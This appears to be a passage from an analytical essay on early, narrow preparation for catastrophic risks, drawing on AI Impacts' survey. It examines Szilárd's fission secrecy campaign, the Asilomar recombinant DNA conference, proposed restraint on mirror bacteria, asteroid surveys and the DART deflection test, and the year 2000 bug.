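AI Impacts offered two explanations. The first is that feedback may be abundant in many kinds of situation, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. In support, it noted that several cases had at first seemed to lack feedback, sometimes even to the people making the preparations. The second is that AI may be unusual, since some researchers argue that people will have only one chance to solve the problem of controlling it, so lessons from hurricanes and wars would not carry over.

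The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and part of the result may come from how AI Impacts found its cases. Efforts that receive feedback produce results that people write about, so a researcher with half an hour is more likely to find them. An effort that went thirty years without any sign of success or failure might leave almost no record.

The ratings also measure whether feedback was available, not whether people used it or whether it covered the part that mattered. People could learn a lot from earlier hurricanes, yet the flood defences of New Orleans failed in 2005. Swiss officers could learn from foreign wars how well a gun worked, but little about whether their own defences would deter an invasion. Grace's example of the ocean current is more useful to a planner than an average rating because it suggests looking for something measurable that is closely connected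 to the feared event.

### What the scores show about narrow measures

The total score is almost no help in judging whether narrow measures do better or worse than broad ones, because specificity has only 2 of the 44 weight points. Changing a case's specificity rating from 10 to 0 would lower its total by 0.45, while increasing its lead time from ten years to twenty would add about 1.1. The difference between a perfectly narrow measure and a perfectly broad one therefore affects the total about as much as four extra years of lead time.

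AI Impacts listed specificity among the criteria on which the past cases were most like AI safety work, because the cases lost an average of only 0.20 points for it. But the most a case could lose was 0.45, and a loss of 0.20 implies an average rating of about 5.6. The typical case was therefore only moderately specific, even though Korzekwa rated some campaigns by their most specific actions.

The weights have the opposite effect on lead time. Cases lost 1.35 points on lead time and the same on feedback, and AI Impacts named these as the two main ways the cases fell short. If all the criteria had counted equally, cases would have lost 0.39 points on lead time and 0.77 on feedback, and lead time would have had the highest average rating of any criterion. The finding that few cases lacked feedback is therefore more robust than the finding that few were early.

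The specificity ratings alone can't show how narrow measures compare with broad ones either. Researchers would also need to know how each case turned out and have a comparison group of early broad measures, such as support for schools or basic science. AI Impacts was searching for narrow efforts, so it had no such group. The outcomes of its most promising cases were also mostly unclear. It didn't know how much influence Fleming's warning had or whether preparations for solar storms were working, and in 2020 nobody had built a quantum computer powerful enough to test the new encryption properly.

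### How firm is the ranking?

Korzekwa gave each case a best guess, a low estimate and a high estimate, intending an 80% chance that several hours of research would produce a score between the low and high estimates. On average, the high estimate was 80% above the low one, so a typical range might run from 4 to 7.2, which is wide enough to cover most of the cases in the survey. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because he combined the criteria as if his errors on them were unrelated. Someone who misunderstands a case after half an hour's reading is likely to misjudge several criteria at once.

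More than half of the cases had a high estimate above 7.24, the best guess for Szilárd's case. At least ten cases therefore each had a 10% or greater chance of scoring higher than his after longer investigation. If those chances were independent, Korzekwa's estimates implied a probability of about 65% that the survey contained at least one case as prescient as Szilárd's, which AI Impacts was using as its standard.

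AI Impacts (2020) called the project a "shallow survey" in a review of its work that year, and its *Sitemap* still listed the project as preliminary in May 2023. No fuller study of the six promising cases appears to have followed.

Starting with old predictions instead of remembered efforts would better separate failed efforts from missing ones. Historians could take a few hundred warnings from, say, 1900 to 1980, then record who acted on each one, how specific the action was and what happened. The prediction of push-button wars would count as a warning that prompted little preparation, and Ehrlich's campaign as action on a poor forecast. The sample would still be biased towards warnings that someone wrote down, but it would include those that were wrong or ignored.

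## Early restraint of research: nuclear fission, recombinant DNA and mirror life

AI Impacts compared the cases in its survey with Szilárd's actions and the Asilomar conference. Szilárd and the scientists at Asilomar both tried to prevent a danger by holding back their own research. This is usually a narrow measure, because not doing an experiment prevents only the harm it might have caused. Scientists also lose whatever they would have learned from it. Since December 2024, biologists have been trying to do the same with mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody can make yet.

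### Szilárd's patent

In 1933, Szilárd, who had recently fled from Germany to England, was wondering how to release the energy inside atoms. He realised that if an atom of some element gave off two neutrons when one hit it, those two could hit two more atoms and release four, then eight, and so on. After eighty doublings, there would be about as many neutrons as atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart (1976), reports that Szilárd warned the British government that the result might be a bomb many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

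He was right about the power, but he didn't know which element, if any, would behave this way. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, until December 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd had been imagining something more like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes a stable atom radioactive. In Szilárd's scheme, that atom would release another neutron, or perhaps two. The patent therefore described what would follow if someone found a suitable reaction.

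Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from his patent. Weart describes it as Szilárd's only means of controlling how others used his work. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted to attract the government's interest, because officials would have to look closely at a secret weapons patent and might then pay for research. AI Impacts notes that he had persuaded the British authorities to accept the patent by 1936. But according to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, it neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Keeping the patent secret could not stop other physicists from having the same idea.

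Leading British physicists thought Szilárd's scheme was unworkable, and they were right about the reactions he had in mind. Wellerstein sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have believed in it. Szilárd had foreseen the danger eleven years ahead, but he lacked the one fact that would have made his forecast convincing.

Szilárd's early start meant he was ready when news of fission became public in January 1939. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that three other physicists, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, each saw that a chain reaction was possible within about a week of one another. So Szilárd's years of thought gave him little advantage in the physics, and he lost some of it when he caught a bad cold before he could contact the others. He was much further ahead in thinking about what physicists should do next.

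### The campaign to withhold fission papers

In 1935, when he still had little to keep secret, Szilárd wrote to the head of physics at Oxford suggesting that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

By the time news of fission broke, Szilárd had moved to New York, where he asked Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" According to Weart, both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a danger he considered unlikely and Szilárd by assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

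A chain reaction is possible only if each fission releases more than one neutron on average, so physicists urgently wanted to measure that number. On 2 February, Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Paris, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

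The Columbia group had just made the same discovery and had reluctantly agreed to delay its own papers. At the end of March, Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

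Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and didn't expect anyone to build an atomic bomb for many years. He also worried that rivals would publish first, making it harder for him to raise money for nuclear power research. A news service had recently reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced the crucial result. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart suggests that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written.

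On 22 April 1939, the French team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. The article prompted physicists in Germany and Britain to approach their governments, and it may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

It is hard to know how much time Szilárd would have gained if Joliot-Curie had agreed. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, which needed ingenuity and a powerful source of radioactivity. But German physicists already knew about fission and could have done the experiment once they saw why it mattered. Weart thinks the campaign came very close to succeeding. This seems overstated, because the campaign would also have had to keep the circulated manuscripts out of Germany for years.

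The plan was fragile because it needed everyone to agree. If seven groups each independently have a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven agree is about 48%. With twenty groups, it is about 12%. Real groups don't decide independently, and in this case that made agreement even less likely. The French were afraid that someone else would publish, and when they published, the Columbia group saw no reason to wait.

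### Did secrecy mislead the German programme?

Szilárd had more success in 1940. In February he held back his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. Fermi and a student then measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work as a moderator, the material that a natural-uranium reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. When Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilárd's side. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper on what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium.

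In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a key step towards plutonium anyway, because they had not noticed its connection to bombs. Their article drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Authors would get credit later, with the original date of their work. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission. The physicists who discovered plutonium that December could not publish the details until after the war (review in Inference, 2021).

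Breit's scheme was easier to run than Szilárd's because it depended on a few editors rather than on every laboratory. It also came as the German army was overrunning France, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier.

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon could conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. If they had seen Fermi's figure, they might have gone back to graphite.

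Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that the German graphite really was worse, mainly because of boron, which absorbs neutrons about 240,000 times as readily as carbon, atom for atom. The table gives their corrected figures.

| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (equivalent parts per million of boron) |
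|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |
| Best American graphite | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Worst American graphite that Fermi tested | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Walther Bothe, who ran the German experiment, was wrong to blame the carbon itself. He had burned a sample and tested the ash for impurities, but some of the boron escaped during burning, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s. He was still right that the graphite he had was impractical for a reactor. American manufacturers could make theirs from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

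German physicists also had much of the missing information already. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that pure carbon would have an absorption cross-section of about 3 millibarns, and another physicist found the boron several months after Bothe's experiment. Fermi's figure might have persuaded them to look harder for purer coke, but they would still have had to find it. Park and colleagues were studying Bothe's experiment rather than American secrecy, but their results suggest that withholding the figure mattered much less than Weart thought. The secrecy may also have misled friendly countries, since British physicists regarded carbon as a poor choice too.

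### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd is best known for encouraging nuclear research rather than restraining it. On 2 August 1939, he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. In the usual account, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

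Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt made much difference. It led to a small committee that paid for experiments, but by about 1941 the Americans thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to build. British scientists, who had worked out that the United States could build one, pushed for a full programme. They sent a report, but according to Ord, the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. A physicist working in Britain then flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped convince influential Americans that a bomb was feasible. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before its major commitment and about $1.8 billion in the three years after it.

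Wellerstein thinks that if Szilárd and Einstein had never written, a similar committee would have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already interested. The first bomb would then have been built at about the same time.

According to MIRI's summary, Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme "in expectation", but that this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Weart is more favourable, concluding that physicists can censor themselves when the danger is deadly enough, and that doing it late is far better than never. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, mainly because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Their system grew into the government's wartime secrecy, which outlasted the war even though its founders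 expected it to be temporary.

All three verdicts could be right, since Grace judges the effect on Germany, Weart judges the success in keeping information inside the United States, and Wellerstein judges the institutions that followed. None of them gives much credit to the earliest action, the patent of 1934, which achieved almost nothing. The censorship that worked came in 1940, when the war had made the danger obvious.

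### The conference at Asilomar

Biologists had far less warning about recombinant DNA. In 1972, Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the result into living *E. coli*, but Robert Pollack, another biologist, objected that this might be dangerous, and Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later, researchers described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms.

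Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique many years ahead. David Baltimore, who helped organise the conference, told her that the scientists there spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. According to MIRI's summary, she concluded that the dangers were relatively immediate rather than long-term.

The voluntary halt lasted from July 1974 until the conference seven months later. As far as Grace could tell, everyone observed it, even scientists who disagreed with it. Attendees at the conference then sorted experiments into four levels of precaution by how dangerous they seemed, and set aside a further group that nobody should do yet. The precautions included physical barriers and weakened strains of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which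 paid for most of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

Most of these measures were useful only if the danger was real. The main exception was better laboratory safety. Using weakened bacteria was nearly as narrow a measure as the halt to research, and the bacteria turned out to be hardier than the scientists had believed.

The feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. One reason, which nobody knew in 1975, is that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature. But the scientists who wanted precautions didn't necessarily think a disaster was likely, and even a small chance of one could have justified the precautions. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have realized how small the dangers were. Grace tentatively gives them the benefit of the doubt, because most of the relevant scientists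 thought the concern was worth acting on.

Laboratory safety might have improved without the conference, but probably later. It was already a concern, and biologists had met at Asilomar about a year and a half earlier to discuss the risks of working with tumour viruses. The government might also have written its own rules, which the scientists were keen to avoid. The scientists' own rules were easy to relax as evidence came in, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research. But MIRI leaves open whether avoiding regulation was good for society. Baltimore thinks the worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural germs, which are probably still more effective as weapons.

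### Would the rules have been enough?

Grace also asked how well the scientists would have coped if some of the new organisms had been deadly but the experiments had looked just as they did in 1975. The rules would have made an escape less likely, but Grace could not tell by how much. She suggested that researchers could find out by checking how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after the conference. Even a large reduction in the risk might not have been enough if a single escape could cause a catastrophe.

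If the experiments had looked much more dangerous on closer study, the scientists could have moved many of them to a stricter containment level. But they would have had to stop the most dangerous ones altogether, because there was nothing stricter than the top level. The rules already barred a few experiments, but halting a large part of the field would have been a much greater sacrifice.

Grace found several reasons to doubt that they would have done it. Most of the people making the decision wanted the research to continue, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever restrict science. Scientists also tended to consider their own experiments safer than other people's. Pollack, who had raised the first objection, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Even the short halt was a compromise, because its organisers limited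 the list of experiments partly so that others would accept it. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for the halt but soon changed his mind.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a short halt on a few experiments, but weak evidence that they would permanently give up a promising line of research. Conditions were also unusually favourable. The field was small, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

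### Mirror bacteria

The scientists who warn about mirror life want people never to create it, or at least not until they have strong evidence that it is safe. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things make proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness.

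Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades. These molecules tend to last a long time in the body because enzymes and the immune system recognise molecules by their shape and often fail to recognise the reversed version. This makes them attractive as medicines, but it would also make a mirror bacterium dangerous.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by writers at the National University of Singapore, explains how a mirror bacterium might spread. It could not use many natural nutrients, but the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it. If it got into a person, an animal or a plant, the immune system might not respond properly, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but these would work much less well without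 help from the immune system.

In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The group had 38 members, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves but changed their minds while analysing the risks.

They thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might be possible in 10 to 30 years. This range includes the 15 years that AI Impacts required, so mirror life may be a better example of early, narrow action than either older case. AI Impacts could not have included it, because its survey dates from 2020.

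The forecast also has a firmer basis than Szilárd's did in 1934, since chemists can already make many of a mirror cell's parts. When a whole mirror cell could be made is much less certain. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. This shows that scientists are getting better at combining such parts, although the cell isn't a mirror cell and, strictly speaking, isn't alive. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that an AI system more powerful than today's could considerably shorten the remaining time.

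### The proposed restraint and the objections

The 2024 group said that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news. The group did not ask for an end to research on mirror molecules. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible want a ban or heavy restrictions.

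*Mirror Life*, a project page from the American research organisation RAND, describes prevention as the only reliable defence. Asilomar's rules assumed that a good enough laboratory could contain a dangerous organism. RAND's researchers think that even the first successful mirror organism might be impossible to contain, and that it would come with few reliable warning signs beforehand.

RAND also rejects secrecy in its July 2026 report, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Secrecy would not work because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and it might make rival countries suspicious. Szilárd wanted to keep physicists in hostile countries out of his agreement, while RAND wants the United States to begin by working with China. Working with a rival makes sense for mirror bacteria because they could harm every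 country, including the one that made them, whereas physicists in 1939 feared a weapon that one side could use against the other.

One objection is that the harm is hypothetical, since nobody can be sure how a mirror bacterium would behave until someone makes one. kz24.news reports that, according to British science advisers, reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. That is a good reason to lower estimates of the chance of deadly infections, but it matters less for the danger to ecosystems, which a bacterium could disrupt without infecting anyone.

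Scientists also disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium any ban should begin. The techniques that advance this work also produce useful medicines and tests. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and one of them, for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed ones. The Straits Times article suggests supervising research more closely as it approaches a self-replicating organism, instead of setting a single cutoff.

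Suppose, using invented figures, that a mirror bacterium would kill 100 million people if it escaped, and that the chance of an escape is 1% without any ban. A ban on creating mirror organisms would halve that chance, saving 500,000 lives in expectation, but 100,000 people would die because scientists missed some medicines. A stricter ban that also covered many mirror molecules would cut the chance by 60%, saving 600,000 lives in expectation, but a million people would die for lack of medicines. The limited ban is worth having because it would save 400,000 lives on balance, whereas the stricter ban would increase expected deaths by the same number.

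With those figures, the extra strictness would be worth it only if the chance of disaster without a ban were above 9%. But if the bacterium would kill all eight billion people, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough. People who agree about the science could therefore support very different limits on research because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be.

Preventing mirror life also depends on people who don't share the concern. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult. RAND's researchers think some scientists may try to create it anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they could control the organism.

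Governments and international bodies began to respond within two years. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, and in September scientists and other experts met in Singapore to work on recommendations. But no ban binds every country, and many funding rules don't apply to privately funded research.

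It is too early to tell what the warning has achieved. It has persuaded some of the people best able to build a mirror bacterium not to try, but none of them could have finished one by now anyway. If nobody has made one by 2050, it may still be unclear whether the restraint worked or the task was too hard.

### Scientific support and the cost of a false alarm

The three cases differ in who supported restraint and in what it would cost if the fear proved wrong.

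| | Fission papers, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time until the danger | Unclear; most physicists thought a bomb many years away or impossible | Almost none | Ten to 30 years |
| Scientific support | A few refugees, then reluctant colleagues | Many leading biologists, with prominent dissenters | Broad, including people who had hoped to build it |
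| Cost of a false alarm | Less open research and slower progress on nuclear power | A seven-month delay to some promising experiments, and safety rules afterwards | Small for the organism itself, larger if a ban covers mirror molecules |

Low scientific concern was one of Berger's reasons to doubt early action. Szilárd's campaign shows why it matters, because he had to persuade people who thought the danger remote and had careers to protect. He later proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, but the government committee did not act on it. The group that warned about mirror life had an easier start because it already included experts in the field. Their involvement is encouraging for mirror life, but it makes the case a poor guide to dangers that most experts dismiss.

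A false alarm also does more harm the longer it restricts research. After Asilomar, biologists went on experimenting under the new rules, learned that the work was fairly safe, and relaxed the rules. A ban on mirror organisms rules out the most direct test of whether they are dangerous. Researchers could still study mirror molecules, for example to learn how strongly the immune system reacts to them, but they might never collect enough evidence to lift the ban. It could stay in place for a century even if the danger was never real. This would be a small loss if mirror organisms have hardly any practical use, as argued in The Straits Times, and a much larger one if someone later finds an important use for them.

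Some of the proposed precautions would be worth having even if mirror bacteria proved harmless. One is for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, which could also make it harder for someone to build an ordinary dangerous virus. Screening is therefore the closest equivalent to Asilomar's laboratory rules. But screening that looks only for natural sequences might miss mirror-image parts, so companies would probably have to design some of it specifically for this threat.

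## Narrow preparation for well-understood threats: asteroids, the year 2000 bug and quantum computers

Preparation should be easier when people know how a threat works and can measure their progress against it than it is for mirror life. In the earlier break-even example, the narrow measure was the better choice if the planner had more than a one in three chance of correctly predicting the form the threat would take. For an asteroid on a collision course, or a computer program that reads the year 2000 as 1900, that chance is close to 100%. A planner still has to ask how likely the harm is, whether the measure works and whether it is worth the cost.

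### Counting the large asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre wide could destroy harvests around the world. Mainzer, Grav and colleagues (2011), in *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects*, cite an estimate that one hits the Earth about every 700,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. In 1998, NASA agreed with Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids that size or larger within ten years.

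Astronomers could see early on that they were behind schedule. Harris and Morrison reported in *NEO News* that 587 of the asteroids had been found by January 2002, and astronomers had until the end of 2008 to find the rest. *A Strategy for Finding Near Earth Objects with the SDSS Telescope* describes a 2003 simulation in which LINEAR, one of the main telescope surveys, could not reach the goal in time.

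To know what share of asteroids they have found, astronomers need to estimate how many they have missed. In *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids*, Harris (2014) uses a method that also works for wildlife. If biologists catch 100 deer in a forest and 90 already have tags from earlier visits, they have probably tagged about 90% of the herd. Similarly, astronomers check how many of the asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue. Some asteroids have orbits that make them hard to see, just as some deer avoid traps, so astronomers correct the result with computer simulations.

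In 2010, an infrared space telescope called WISE searched the whole sky, detecting asteroids in the same way whether or not anyone had seen them before. It found 175 asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and all but 16 of them, about 91%, were already known. Mainzer and colleagues simulated the search on 25 artificial populations of 50,000 asteroids each to work out what the telescope would have missed. They estimated that there were 981 large asteroids and that astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93%.

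In 2011, almost three years after the deadline, NASA JPL's *WISE Revises Numbers of Asteroids Near Earth* announced that the agency had met its goal. The total number of asteroids is an estimate, so nobody can say exactly when the catalogue passed 90%.

The sizes are estimates too. Ordinary telescopes measure how bright an asteroid is, and a large dark one can look as bright as a small pale one. Harris and Morrison used a brightness limit as a stand-in for a diameter of one kilometre. By the formula that Mainzer and colleagues give, an asteroid at that limit is about 1.9 km wide if it reflects 3% of the light, but only 0.8 km wide if it reflects 17%. Infrared telescopes give better size estimates because they detect the asteroid's own heat.

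In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are 830 large asteroids, give or take 60. That is fewer than the 911 that astronomers had supposedly found by 2011, so the two teams must have disagreed about whether some asteroids were larger than one kilometre. The search was clearly close to complete on either estimate, but a figure such as 93% is less exact than it looks.

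### The value of good news

None of the known large asteroids will threaten the Earth in the next few centuries, according to *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth*, a reprint of NASA's 2011 press release. If the 7% not yet found are as likely to hit us as the others seemed before they were found, the chance of a large impact this century is about 1 in 100,000, down from 1 in 7,000.

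The search would have saved lives only if astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course and somebody had then acted on the warning. Suppose that a search finds 93% of the large asteroids and that, with decades of warning, engineers have a 50% chance of deflecting one. As estimated before the search begins, the two measures together lower the chance of a large impact by about 1 in 15,000 per century. Without any prospect of deflection, the search wouldn't lower that chance, although people warned of an impact could still store food. A spacecraft built to deflect asteroids would be nearly useless without a search, because nobody would know where to send it.

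Since the asteroid survey, the estimated chance of needing a spacecraft to deflect a large asteroid this century has fallen to about one-fourteenth of the earlier estimate. This is valuable mainly because it saves money. The survey was cheap, so it made sense to search before building anything. Ord would call this course setting, even though the work addresses only one threat.

The reassurance applies only to large asteroids. Mainzer and colleagues left comets out of their count, and astronomers have yet to catalogue most asteroids big enough to destroy a city. In 2005, Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By April 2025 the agency had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Asteroid 2019 OK, which was 60 to 130 metres wide, passed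 inside the Moon's orbit on the day astronomers discovered it.

Progress on these smaller asteroids also looks slower partly because astronomers now think there are more of them. In 2011, Mainzer and colleagues estimated that about 13,200 were wider than 140 metres. Nesvorný and colleagues later estimated 20,000. A catalogue of 9,000 would be 68% complete by the older estimate but 45% by the newer one.

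NASA is building an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects the catalogue to be about 76% complete after the telescope's first five years. Although the amount of work left is known, tight funding has delayed the launch from 2026 to as late as June 2028 and helped raise the telescope's cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General also found that NASA's planetary defence office had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it in May 2025.

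### What DART showed about deflection

On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The spacecraft weighed about 570 kg and was travelling at about 22,500 km an hour. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. NASA chose the pair because astronomers could measure the effect of the crash by timing Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes beforehand.

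Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that the impact shortened the asteroid's orbit by 33 minutes, give or take one. The orbit would have become only about 7 minutes shorter if Dimorphos had simply absorbed the DART spacecraft's momentum. Most of the extra push came from rubble that flew off backwards and drove the asteroid forwards, as exhaust drives a rocket.

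Researchers measure this effect with β, the total momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. β is 1 if the rubble added nothing, and more than 2 if the rubble added more momentum than the spacecraft did. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives a range of 2.2 to 4.9 for Dimorphos, depending on its density, which nobody had measured. A more solid asteroid might throw off less rubble and so take several times as many spacecraft to deflect.

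Dimorphos changed speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026), which says that such a small change could be enough if the warning came early. By a rough calculation, an asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth would need this change about 25 years ahead to miss. It would have to shift by about the Earth's radius, or 6,400 km. A push along its path also changes the length of its orbit round the Sun, so its position shifts about three times as far as the change in speed alone would suggest.

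The time needed grows with the asteroid's mass. All else being equal, one DART-sized impact would take about a year and a half to move a 60-metre asteroid far enough, but more than 7,000 years to move one a kilometre wide. NASA could send larger spacecraft or several of them, and it has considered nuclear explosions, but it has tried only the impact method. DART is therefore good evidence that people could deflect a smaller asteroid with enough warning, but weak evidence about the large ones that the 1998 search was meant to find.

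A European spacecraft, Hera, reached Dimorphos in November 2026 to inspect the damage. Its pictures show a crater across the asteroid and one flattened side, according to *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), a Russian-language article from ixbt.com. Hundreds of previously unknown boulders, each several metres wide, are orbiting the pair. Hera's scientists also plan to work out the asteroid's mass. *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, says this will help them predict how other asteroids would respond. Few people preparing for a disaster can test their methods on a harmless target and measure the results afterwards.

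### The alarm over 2024 YR4

In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In January 2025, the chance passed 1%, the level at which NASA has to notify other parts of the government, and the International Asteroid Warning Network sent out its first warning of this kind. The chance peaked at 3.1%, according to Particle.news' *NASA Rules Out 2032 Lunar Impact From Asteroid 2024 YR4*, and by the end of February it was negligible.

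The rise before the fall was normal and didn't mean that astronomers had made a mistake. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it is on that line, the chance of impact is about 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. Officials who panic at the first increase will therefore nearly always do so needlessly.

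When the asteroid faded from view that spring, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but a team found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that the asteroid will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 km.

Waiting was the right choice because the next few weeks of observations were likely to settle the question, and almost eight years were left. The choice could easily have been harder. If the asteroid had faded from view while the chance of impact was still 3%, and nobody had thought of using Webb, governments would have had to choose between building a spacecraft they would probably never need and waiting until 2028. Waiting would have left about four years to build one, reach the asteroid and move it far enough.

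### The year 2000 bug

Fixing the world's computers before 2000 was also narrow preparation, but most of the work began late. To save expensive memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had often stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34, but in 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s.

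People preparing for the year 2000 bug knew the exact date of the threat and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Some faults also appeared early, for instance when shop tills rejected bank cards that expired in 2000. These advantages help explain why AI Impacts considered the problem easy to solve even late.

Preparing for the year 2000 bug was still expensive. The US Department of Commerce estimated American spending at about $100 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner had forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many firms also took the chance to replace old machines that they would soon have replaced anyway.

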